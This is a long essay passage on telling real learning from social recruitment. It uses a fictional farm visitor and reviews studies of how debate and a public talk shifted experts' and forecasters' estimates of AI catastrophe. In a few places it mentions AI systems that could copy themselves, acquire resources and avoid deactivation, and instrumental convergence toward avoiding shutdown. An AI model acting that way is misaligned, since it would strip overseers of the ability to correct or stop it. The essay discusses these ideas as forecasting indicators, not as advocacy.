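A person who does notice a change in her beliefs may be satisfied with it because the new view makes so much sense to her. *The seductions of clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, argues that this feeling is a poor guide. People don't have time to investigate everything, so they keep thinking when they feel confused and stop when things seem clear. Anything that makes a view seem clear too early will end the inquiry before the person finds the flaws.

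Nguyen explains how this could happen. People who understand something can normally see how facts connect, explain new cases quickly and communicate their explanations to others, all of which feels good. A system of ideas can provide the same pleasures without being accurate. The inventors of such a system even have an advantage over honest inquirers, since they can choose the categories that are easiest to apply, whether or not they fit the facts. Nguyen cites a flat-earth believer who told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable".

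This can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen once worked at a university that coded students' test scores under official "learning outcomes". A database passed the results upwards as evidence that the department, and ultimately the university, was achieving its core values. When he entered a batch of scores, he could trace their connection to those values and explain it in terms that every administrator would accept. He felt strongly that he understood something, although the scores were an imperfect measure of whether students had received a good education.

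By her fourth month, Marta could probably explain a thin row of carrots in one sentence by looking up its sowing day in the calendar. This would have been just as easy if the moon had no effect on carrots, so her fluency was evidence only that she had learned the calendar.

Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that "go down just a little too sweetly", which means investigating them harder rather than rejecting them. Some true theories, such as Darwin's, also explain a great deal with little effort, and a sound theory should survive the extra investigation. Nguyen presents his account of clarity as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024) goes somewhat further in *The dark side of clarity*, arguing that experiences of clarity may sometimes compel a belief.

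### Worldviews with an answer for every critic

Marta could have tested her new understanding by putting objections to the farmers. This works badly if a worldview has an answer to every objection. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman, distinguishes between such answers that people add from outside to protect a belief system and those built into the system itself. Boudry's thesis *Here be Dragons* (2011), which includes the paper, lists five types: moving targets, explanations made up after the event, conspiracy thinking, changes to the rules of play and invisible escape clauses.

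The farmers' habit of blaming failed crops on careless handling of the seed was an escape clause. They could also have made their claim a moving target. A grower might tell visitors that the moon governs growth, but if an agronomist objects, he might say only that a calendar makes people pay attention to their fields. Once the agronomist has gone, the grower can return to the bolder claim. Boudry and Braeckman note that a skilled pseudoscientist may use this ambiguity to accuse critics of misrepresenting him.

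Conspiracy thinking can turn criticism into apparent support. Nguyen discusses the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose followers expected the liberal media to accuse him of falsehoods. When the accusations came, they seemed to confirm that he had been right about the media. But journalists would probably have criticised him whether he was honest or not, so the fulfilled prediction gave little reason to trust him. *On Epistemic Black Holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2023) describes an extreme version, in which a belief system posits intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection, so believers expect searches for them to find nothing.

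Sensible people also defend their theories against awkward facts, and real conspirators do hide evidence, as Watergate showed. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. This was a good defence because they could use it to work out where to point a telescope, and they found Neptune. Marta could have tested the farmers' excuse in the same way by recording how carefully each person handled the seed, before anyone knew how the crop would turn out.

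If members of a group can answer every objection, Marta learns very little from the fact that they answered hers. She needs checks that don't depend on how satisfied she feels or how well the group argues. Seven are worth considering, though each can fail.

### Keeping a record before and during the stay

The simplest remedy for a poor memory is to write down credences and reasons before immersion. Marta could have recorded that she gave the claim about yields a credence of 0.02, that she knew of no way for the moon to affect a seed, and that a clear result from a plot trial would raise her credence to about 0.25. The last entry is the most useful because it lets her compare the change in her credence with the evidence she actually saw. A rise from 0.02 to 0.5 would be right after several good trials, but she couldn't tell from those two numbers alone whether it was justified.

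A person who has written down a credence of 0.02 may cling to it because she would be embarrassed to cross it out. She also can't decide in advance how much weight to give an argument she has never heard, so if a good new argument changes her mind, the change may look like drift when she checks her notes.

Greenwald (1975) discusses two experiments in which people wrote an essay and researchers drew their attention to their earlier opinions. In one, researchers reminded some people after the essay of opinions they had stated a week earlier. In the other, people thought about their opinions before writing, without having stated them. The experiments produced different patterns of results, possibly because of these differences in method, so it isn't clear whether a reminder reduces unwarranted change or only reveals it.

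During the stay, a visitor can write down the observation or argument behind each shift in her credence and estimate its likelihood ratio. She can usually name one if she has learned something, but may have nothing to write if she has mostly enjoyed the company.

People readily name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. One, a psychology professor, said instead that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

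Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he gave them the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people explain their own thinking, they often pick whatever seems a likely cause. A good argument seems a much more likely cause of a belief than six months of pleasant suppers, so Marta might credit an argument even if the suppers had changed her mind. Critics have disputed how widely this conclusion applies, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often report the real cause correctly when it is obvious.

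Dated notes can help Marta check whether an argument changed her mind. If her credence rose in the third month and she first heard the argument in the fifth, the argument can't have caused the rise. She can also imagine that somebody has refuted the argument. If she would still be half convinced, her belief doesn't depend on it.

### Trying the new reasons on outsiders and opponents

Marta had practice explaining the calendar to visitors on open days, but few of them would have known enough to spot a mistake. An agronomist who had never used a lunar calendar would be a better listener. Marta would have to restate her reasons in ordinary words, without "closed days" or any other term from the farm. Nguyen points out that ideas expressed in an institution's standard language seem clear to insiders because they already know what to do with them. If Marta couldn't give her reasons without the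 farm's vocabulary, she had probably learned little more than a way of talking.

This test is the most likely to misclassify learning as recruitment. A follower of Copernicus who had to defend the theory using only the old meaning of "planet" would have sounded confused. Nguyen quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who thinks understanding often requires people to fit new information into a system of thought that isn't yet ready for it. The agronomist may also be used to evidence in the form of a trial, and find anything else muddled only because it is unfamiliar.

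Marta can make the test fairer by first teaching the agronomist the new concept, then asking whether the reasons would support the conclusion for someone who used that concept. This also exposes the agronomist to the worldview, but only for an afternoon and without six months of friendship. If a patient and competent listener understands the concept and still can't see why the reasons support the conclusion, Marta has more reason to doubt herself.

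Spending equal effort inside the opposite view tests how easily a person is persuaded more than it tests her reasons. Scott Alexander read several historians who contradicted one another and discovered how easily they could persuade him. A person can compare communities in the same way. Marta's years at the institute were not an equal experience of the other side, though she might think they were, because her colleagues had ignored the calendar. They had never asked her to argue against it in front of visitors or made their friendship depend on her doing so.

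If she ended each stay agreeing with her hosts, her final opinion would depend on whom she had visited last. She should compare how far each stay moved her and ask what she saw in each that could explain it. Moving in both directions can be reasonable, because one group may have good evidence that the other lacks. The test also takes another six months, and some views are so poorly supported that nobody should spend half a year on them for the sake of balance.

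Experimenters have tried a version of this test with groups. The study of debaters compared people who argued opposite sides of a motion, and Wolfe and Williams's experiments compared students who read opposing articles. Each person argued or read only one side, so these experiments show how much people in general are swayed. A visitor would need to try both sides to find out how much she is swayed herself.

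### Checking forecasts that the two views make differently

Nguyen notes that some subjects have obvious tests of success. If engineers have a bad theory of bridges, their bridges fall down. In morality and art, and for laypeople in much of social science, nothing so obvious happens when someone reasons badly. He cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who thinks scientists should judge an explanation by how well it predicts and largely ignore whether it feels right.

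A forecast helps only if its probability differs between the two views. Suppose the farmers put the chance that one bed of beans will outyield another at 70%, and agronomists put it at 20%. If that bed does yield more, Marta should multiply the odds she gives the calendar by 70/20, or 3.5, raising her credence from 0.02 to about 0.07. Three such successes, if independent, would raise it to about 0.47. A failure would multiply the odds by 30/80, or about 0.38, canceling most of one success.

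She has to write down the forecast with a date and agree beforehand on what would count as a failure, or the farmers could explain away a bad result. She should also choose the beds herself, because the farmers might know which ones have better soil. A prediction that critics will attack the group doesn't test the group's beliefs if critics would attack it whether or not those beliefs were true.

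In many disputes, there is no suitable forecast to check, because the two views may predict the same events for decades or disagree only about something nobody can observe. Even a good new theory can predict poorly at first. Copernicus's system initially predicted the positions of the planets no better than the older one, so an astronomer who relied only on forecasts would have had little reason to adopt it. A few results can also mislead by chance, especially if a visitor remembers the successes and stops checking when they outnumber the failures.

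### Leaving, and listening to those who have left

A visitor can leave for some months and then measure her credence again. The friends she made there will influence her less once she is home, but any good arguments she heard will still be good. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN had mostly lost their new opinions when researchers surveyed them again.

Those viewers had gone back to watching Fox, however, and Marta would be going back to an institute where people laugh at lunar planting. Her credence might fall because of her colleagues or because she had forgotten good evidence. She can partly separate these possibilities by measuring her credence twice, once from memory and once after rereading her notes from the farm. If the notes restore her confidence, forgetting probably caused much of the fall. If she finds them weak, she should ask whether she can identify a flaw or has only become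 embarrassed by them.

A belief that survives time away isn't necessarily warranted. Bennington graduates kept their new politics for decades, partly because many chose husbands and friends who shared them. Marta would likewise learn less from her months away if she phoned the farm every weekend.

The remaining test is to watch how the group treats members who doubt or leave. If doubters lose their friends, those who remain have a strong reason to keep quiet, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nguyen distinguishes a bubble, whose members don't hear the other side, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust it. Marta could find out which she was in by bringing up an agronomist's objection at supper. Farmers in a bubble would be curious or puzzled, while those in an echo chamber would suspect that someone had paid him to say it.

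She should also speak to someone who has left, and compare that person's reasons for leaving with the ones the group gives. Leavers have their own grievances, though, and some, like the deprogrammed former Moonies, were pressured to condemn what they left. A more informative test is whether members can name someone who understood their view well and still rejected it. If they say that everyone who understands it agrees, they have defined understanding so that no critic can qualify.

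A visitor can use the test to judge how much pressure she was under, but she needs other evidence to learn whether the group's beliefs are true. A group can be kind and still be wrong. The farmers, for example, might have been friendly to a grower who gave up the calendar. Harsh treatment doesn't show that a group is wrong either, since a medical association may rightly expel a doctor who sells a false cure for cancer. Teachers of difficult subjects also tell beginners that they don't understand yet, and they are often correct.

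### Recruitment to a true view and learning through new concepts

The tests differ most in two difficult cases. In one, belonging to the group has led someone to a belief that happens to be true. In the other, she has learned something real but can't yet justify it by the standards she started with.

| Test | Can it catch recruitment to a true view? | Might it wrongly flag learning through new concepts? | Has anyone tried it experimentally? |
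|---|---|---|---|
| Record credences and reasons | Yes, if the record says what evidence would be worth | Yes | Partly, with reminders of earlier opinions |
| Name the cause of each shift | Yes, but people often name the wrong cause | Yes, if the learning is hard to put into words | Yes, for reports about causes, with poor results |
| Restate reasons to an outsider | Yes, unless the outsider already agrees | Yes, more than any other | No known trial |
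| Enter the opposite view | Yes | Sometimes, if both sides have something to teach | Partly, by comparing groups |
| Check differing forecasts | No | Rarely, if both sides can state the forecast | Not as a test of immersion |
| Leave and measure again | Sometimes | Yes, if the concepts fade without practice | Partly, by following people up |
| Watch the treatment of doubters | It can reveal pressure, whoever is right | Yes, where beginners need long training | No known trial |

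The young man who picked up a true belief about smoking from his running club would do very well on forecasts, because smokers would go on getting lung cancer more often than non-smokers, as he expected. Forecasts test the belief, not how he acquired it. He would show that he had taken it from his friends without learning the evidence if he tried and failed to name that evidence, or if he spent as long among friends who laughed at health warnings and came to agree with them. Once he has checked the forecasts himself, though, he has a good reason to keep the belief.

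An outsider who already shares a convert's new belief would probably not notice that he had been recruited to it. A doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer, for example, may accept a weak argument for it because the conclusion is right. The convert would learn more by asking her whether a similar argument would convince her of something she doubted.

A visitor who has learned through new concepts has the opposite problem. She may fail these tests because her old notes, her colleagues and her own first attempts at an explanation all reflect the standards she had before she went. She could still show that she has learned something by making better forecasts than before about events both sides can recognise. If Marta had begun to predict harvests more accurately than the agronomists, on beds she had chosen herself, she would have had good reason to trust what she had learned, even if she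 couldn't yet explain it to them. If she could neither explain it nor predict anything better, she should move her credence most of the way back towards 0.02.

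## What engagement with the other side has done to estimates of AI risk

At researchers' request, some people who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence have written down their credences before engaging with the other side. Fieldworkers and converts seldom did this before they met the people who changed them. The disagreement is between two loose camps, with many people somewhere in between. The concerned camp thinks there is a substantial probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe this century, and the sceptical camp thinks this is very unlikely.

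Sceptics in this sense may still expect AI to become very capable. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked both camps how likely AI was to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median estimate was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. One sceptic added that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be high.

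### Eight weeks of organised argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent prediction records. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some commentators suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for concern, and others that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

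In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

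The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The organisers gave the sceptics extra preparation, asking them to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk, and arranging three question sessions with experts on the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

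At the beginning and end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Camp | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
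| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Nearly all the change in percentage points was in the concerned camp's median. The two camps' changes were closer in size when measured as odds, with the concerned camp's median odds falling by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptical camp's rising by about a fifth. The concerned camp's median probability was 250 times the sceptical camp's at the start and still about 167 times at the end.

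The sceptics' median estimate rose but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their small movements are consistent with open minds. A rational person's expected future credence equals her present one, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that she will ever put it at 1%.

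Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would fall short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

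The three who cited the public response were probably learning, since a catastrophe is less likely if people act to prevent it, but they could have learned about that response from a newspaper. The institute had no comparison group that made forecasts in April and again in May without talking to the other camp, so nobody can tell how much the conversations affected their forecasts.

The participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, and at about 23% if it didn't. Yet one participant's estimate fell from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because public attitudes had shifted and a slowdown in research seemed more likely. Someone who lists in advance what would change her mind, as Marta could have done, may find that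 the list was wrong.

### Understanding without agreement

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' account of the sceptical case largely matched the sceptics' own. Both groups said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the arguments for concern are mostly theoretical. The sceptics likewise described the case for concern. They wrote that AI was advancing faster than people had predicted and that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, was technically difficult. They also cited instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

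This is good evidence that ignorance of the other side's arguments was not the main cause of the disagreement, though the organisers themselves judged how well each camp understood the other. They didn't ask participants whether the other camp had understood them, and some participants complained that it hadn't. In Kuhn's terms, the participants had learned to translate each other's views. But none had spent months living or working with the other camp, so the project tested the effect of argument much more than the effect of companionship.

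The two camps also differed over what counts as good evidence. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that both sides multiplied the probabilities of several steps. Sceptics did this for everything that would have to happen for humanity to die out and got a low probability of extinction, while concerned participants did it for everything that would have to happen for humanity to survive and got a low probability of survival. Each camp started with a different idea of what would happen by default.

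Sceptics relied more on how quickly the world has usually changed. They also tend to see the world as more resilient, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The concerned camp thought past rates of change were a poor guide to a technology that might exceed human intelligence. Neither camp gave much weight to the other's favourite kind of argument, so another month of exchanging arguments would probably not have narrowed the disagreement much.

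The sceptics and the concerned participants were closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned camp's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

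It is hard to say whether people in the AI dispute change their minds less often than people in other disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who worked with their opponents on other questions. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These answers rely on memory, and people remember their former opinions badly, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues had written forecasts from both dates.

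### What each camp would accept as a reason to change

The participants also looked for early indicators, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 and forecast several dozen of them. For each of these, a participant gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. An indicator was informative if it was reasonably likely to happen and likely to change the estimate substantially.

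Among the indicators due by 2030, the most informative for each camp was a change of opinion among its own peers. If the median superforecaster from the tournament came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or higher, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. Concerned participants would adjust somewhat to the change among superforecasters, but much less than to the change on their own side.

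Rosenberg and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that people treat a change of view among thinkers they trust as a sign of new evidence, which would be a form of learning. But people may also follow their peers to stay part of the group, and their forecasts would look the same. Researchers could separate the two by asking participants how much they would change their forecasts if their peers had been persuaded by an argument the participants had already examined and found weak. Those who would still change their forecasts just as much would be following their peers more than their peers' evidence.

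As with Marta's forty farmers, the agreement of the alignment researchers would count for less if they had mostly persuaded one another.

The question expected to do the most to bring the camps together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant put the probability at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%. For a typical pair from opposite camps, learning the answer should remove only about 5% of their disagreement about AI risk.

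One such pair, with the aliases Blake and Yael, shows why. Blake, a sceptic, began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. A positive finding by METR would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, leaving them further apart. If METR found nothing, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Their expected agreement comes mainly from the chance that METR finds nothing and Yael's estimate falls. Some other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake to a positive finding, but they thought one very unlikely.

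The deadline for most of the indicators is 2030, so it is too early to count an event that hasn't happened yet as a failure. Even a major advance might do little to settle the dispute. Participants considered whether AI would solve a famous mathematics problem, such as the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics put the chance at 20% and the concerned camp at 10%, but neither group expected the result to change their risk estimates much. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant's would be 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

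In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected this in 2030. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite work showing that AI had reached that standard by 2025. The superforecasters' date was therefore too late by ten years and the experts' by five. This is a reason to give the experts' forecasts of AI progress somewhat more weight, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because the two camps disagree more about what powerful AI will do than about whether it is coming.

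### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a much shorter encounter. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute is firmly in the concerned camp. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

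About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
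|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. No expert raised their estimate, and only two (20%) lowered theirs, so the fall among experts may be due to chance. The rise among newcomers is much clearer.

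Most of the audience was already concerned about AI risk, so this was a poor test of what happens when people engage with the other side. Apart from the clause about unimpeded companies, the question came from a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher answered 5%. The Harvard audience's median answer in the first survey was in the 40% to 60% range. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people Soares hadn't persuaded were less likely to fill in the second, the true average change was smaller than measured.

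Both researchers were on the stage, one of them as the speaker, as they openly state. This is a reason to look closely at how they interpret their figures, because a speaker would naturally like to think that he informed his audience. It gives no reason to distrust the figures themselves, since the surveys were anonymous and the questions identical.

Kestin and Soares treat a rise in confidence as additional evidence that people were updating their beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the audience's average confidence in its estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and people whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. This is a reasonable sign that people's opinions really changed and that they weren't ticking boxes at random, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds because of good evidence.

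Recruitment also makes people more confident. The debaters who had drawn their side by lot became more confident in that side's case, and Nguyen's flat-earth believer felt that the universe was more manageable. If confidence rises as often in recruited people as in people who have learned, a rise doesn't help distinguish the two groups, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Learning can even lower confidence. A newcomer who had heard only one side might reasonably become less sure after Kestin's counterarguments.

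The link between higher estimates and higher confidence may also come from the newcomers. They had the largest average rise in both, gaining 0.80 on the confidence scale. This would tend to make the two rises go together in the whole audience, even if neither causes the other.

Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favouring a general tendency for estimates to rise over an even chance of rising or falling. This is strong evidence that the audience moved upwards, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments were good.

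The newcomers' larger change is just as ambiguous. They had the most to learn, since experts may already have heard the arguments years ago. But they were also the least able to spot a weak argument, which is why Levy would have warned them about such a talk. Some may also have given the answer they thought was expected, though this is less likely because the survey was anonymous.

A second event could separate these explanations better. The organisers could assign volunteers at random to hear either Soares or an equally capable sceptic, with the same moderator and the same amount of time. If newcomers moved up by 12 points after one talk and down by 12 after the other, most of the change would depend on who was speaking. A survey some months later would show whether the change lasted, and questions about the content of the arguments would show whether the people who understood them best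 moved furthest.

### Experts who know the vocabulary

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people who work on AI, and 111 took part. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

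Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

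Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. He calls the connection strong, but it looks modest in his data. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

The link between knowing AI safety ideas and worrying about AI risk has three possible explanations. It could be learning, if people study the ideas and become concerned because they find good arguments in them. It could be selection, if people who are already worried are the ones who study the ideas, since someone who thinks the whole subject is science fiction has no reason to find out what scalable oversight means. It could also be recruitment, if people join a group of safety researchers and pick up both its vocabulary and its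 estimates. On Marta's farm, the people who could explain a closed day were also the most likely to believe in the calendar, but this was not evidence that the moon affects crops.

The safety researchers may account for much of the correlation, because they knew the vocabulary best and were by far the most concerned. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether it holds among other experts. The low response rate is also a problem, because experts who care about AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

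Field's questions about safety concepts also tested only one camp's vocabulary. He found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity with how AI works. Neither argument is strong without evidence about whether people's knowledge or their views came first.

Two results from the forecasting projects count against unfamiliarity as a general explanation. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration could describe instrumental convergence and still ended with an estimate of 0.12%. In the earlier tournament, participants also predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among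 experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The better predictors were less worried, but they may not have understood others' views better, because people who assume that others think roughly as they do will predict badly if their own estimates are unusually high.

Field included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, one of them by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 for each passage, and they read for less than five minutes. The result makes it unlikely that a few pages would convert most sceptical experts, but a serious course might still have an effect.

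Better data could separate the three explanations.

| What researchers would measure | Learning | Selection | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern before people first meet the ideas | Ordinary | Already high | Ordinary |
| Effect of a randomly assigned course that people read alone | Concern rises | No change | Little change |
| Effect of adding friendly, concerned company but no new arguments | Little change | No change | Concern rises |

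Repetition can persuade people even when they read alone, so researchers would also need to test a sceptical course of the same length to see whether it shifted people's estimates of AI risk equally far in the opposite direction.

Selection would be the easiest of the three to check. An AI safety fellowship with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lot, then ask all of them for their estimates a year later. The applicants who missed out would have been just as interested at the start as those who got in, so any difference between the two groups would come from what happened during the fellowship.

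## Social pressure around the AI risk camps and how a newcomer can test for it

Without a study that assigns fellowships at random, a newcomer has to judge the social pressures around AI risk from what people say about them. Much of this testimony, including many of the warnings about AI companies, comes from people in or close to the camp concerned about AI risk.

### How the concerned camp recruits

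In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) imagine a computer science student who worries about the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines cleverer than people, and follows online forums about AI and the future. What she reads persuades her to choose a career in reducing AI risk, and she takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums.

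Ahmed and colleagues think many real careers resemble this one. They call the people who follow such paths an "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The community forms its opinions through forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

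The student therefore gets her arguments, her forecasts and her career advice from people who know one another. Their agreement, like that of Marta's forty farmers, may be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. But medical students also get their friends, jobs and opinions from one profession, and most of what they learn is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes the field's reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it.

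The field has grown partly because people paid for it to grow. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing AI risk in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025, many of them through deliberate recruiting and training. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has a team for this work that gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to a team member in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. An advertisement on a forum page about *AI safety* offered experienced researchers between $155,000 and $285,000 for a residency at MATS, a training programme in the field. Someone earning that much has a financial reason not to conclude that the risk is negligible.

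Friendship adds to the pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers around San Francisco and London who share offices and homes and date one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told the magazine that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The article's criticism is more credible than praise would have been, because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, helped to build the field.

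### People who lose their bearings

Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Her *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) draws on twelve years of conversations with, she estimates, a few hundred people who were starting to take radical AI scenarios seriously. She thinks that taking these scenarios seriously often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion. Some wondered whether they could ever justify buying hot cocoa again. Others could no longer enjoy a day at the beach because their friends' chatter had nothing to do with what they thought would happen to everyone. Some decided to assume that a particular person at a safety organisation knew better than they did what they should do with their careers. People who defer to someone that much will probably adopt that person's credences too.

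Salamon also worries about what her workshops did. People arrive with what she calls an epistemic immune system, habits that protect them from nonsense, such as saying "I don't know" when they lack solid evidence or keeping away from groups that seem odd. These habits also make it harder to think about AI risk, so in trying to help with that, the workshops sometimes weakened them and made people less able to detect false claims. She had made a similar mistake as a maths tutor, unconsciously training her students to act as if her explanations made sense.

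Salamon had good reason to think well of the workshops, so her criticism of them deserves some weight. But she reports impressions and has no comparison group of people who came to worry about AI on their own. She also describes pressure in the other direction. Many people told her they avoided the subject because they feared it would destabilise them, and someone who keeps their estimate of the risk low for that reason hasn't weighed the evidence either.

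Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays inspired the workshops, taught readers a nearly identical test for unwarranted belief change. The workshop leaders knew it well but, by Salamon's account, still weakened people's defences.

### Ridicule, pay and silence

Sceptics have also had social reasons to keep their views. In 2010 Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the sceptical forecasters later had to read, complained on GiveWell's blog that many people laughed off discussion of AI risk. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

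A researcher who stayed sceptical to avoid ridicule was in the same position as Marta's colleague Joost. That pressure has probably eased, since Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. In some departments, a student may now have more to gain from being concerned about AI risk than from doubting it.

AI companies don't fit neatly into either camp. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind have expressed concern about catastrophic risks. An employee can therefore say openly that AI might kill everyone. She would find it more awkward to say that her own company is making this more likely and should stop, so working there may affect her view of the company's role more than her estimate of the risk.

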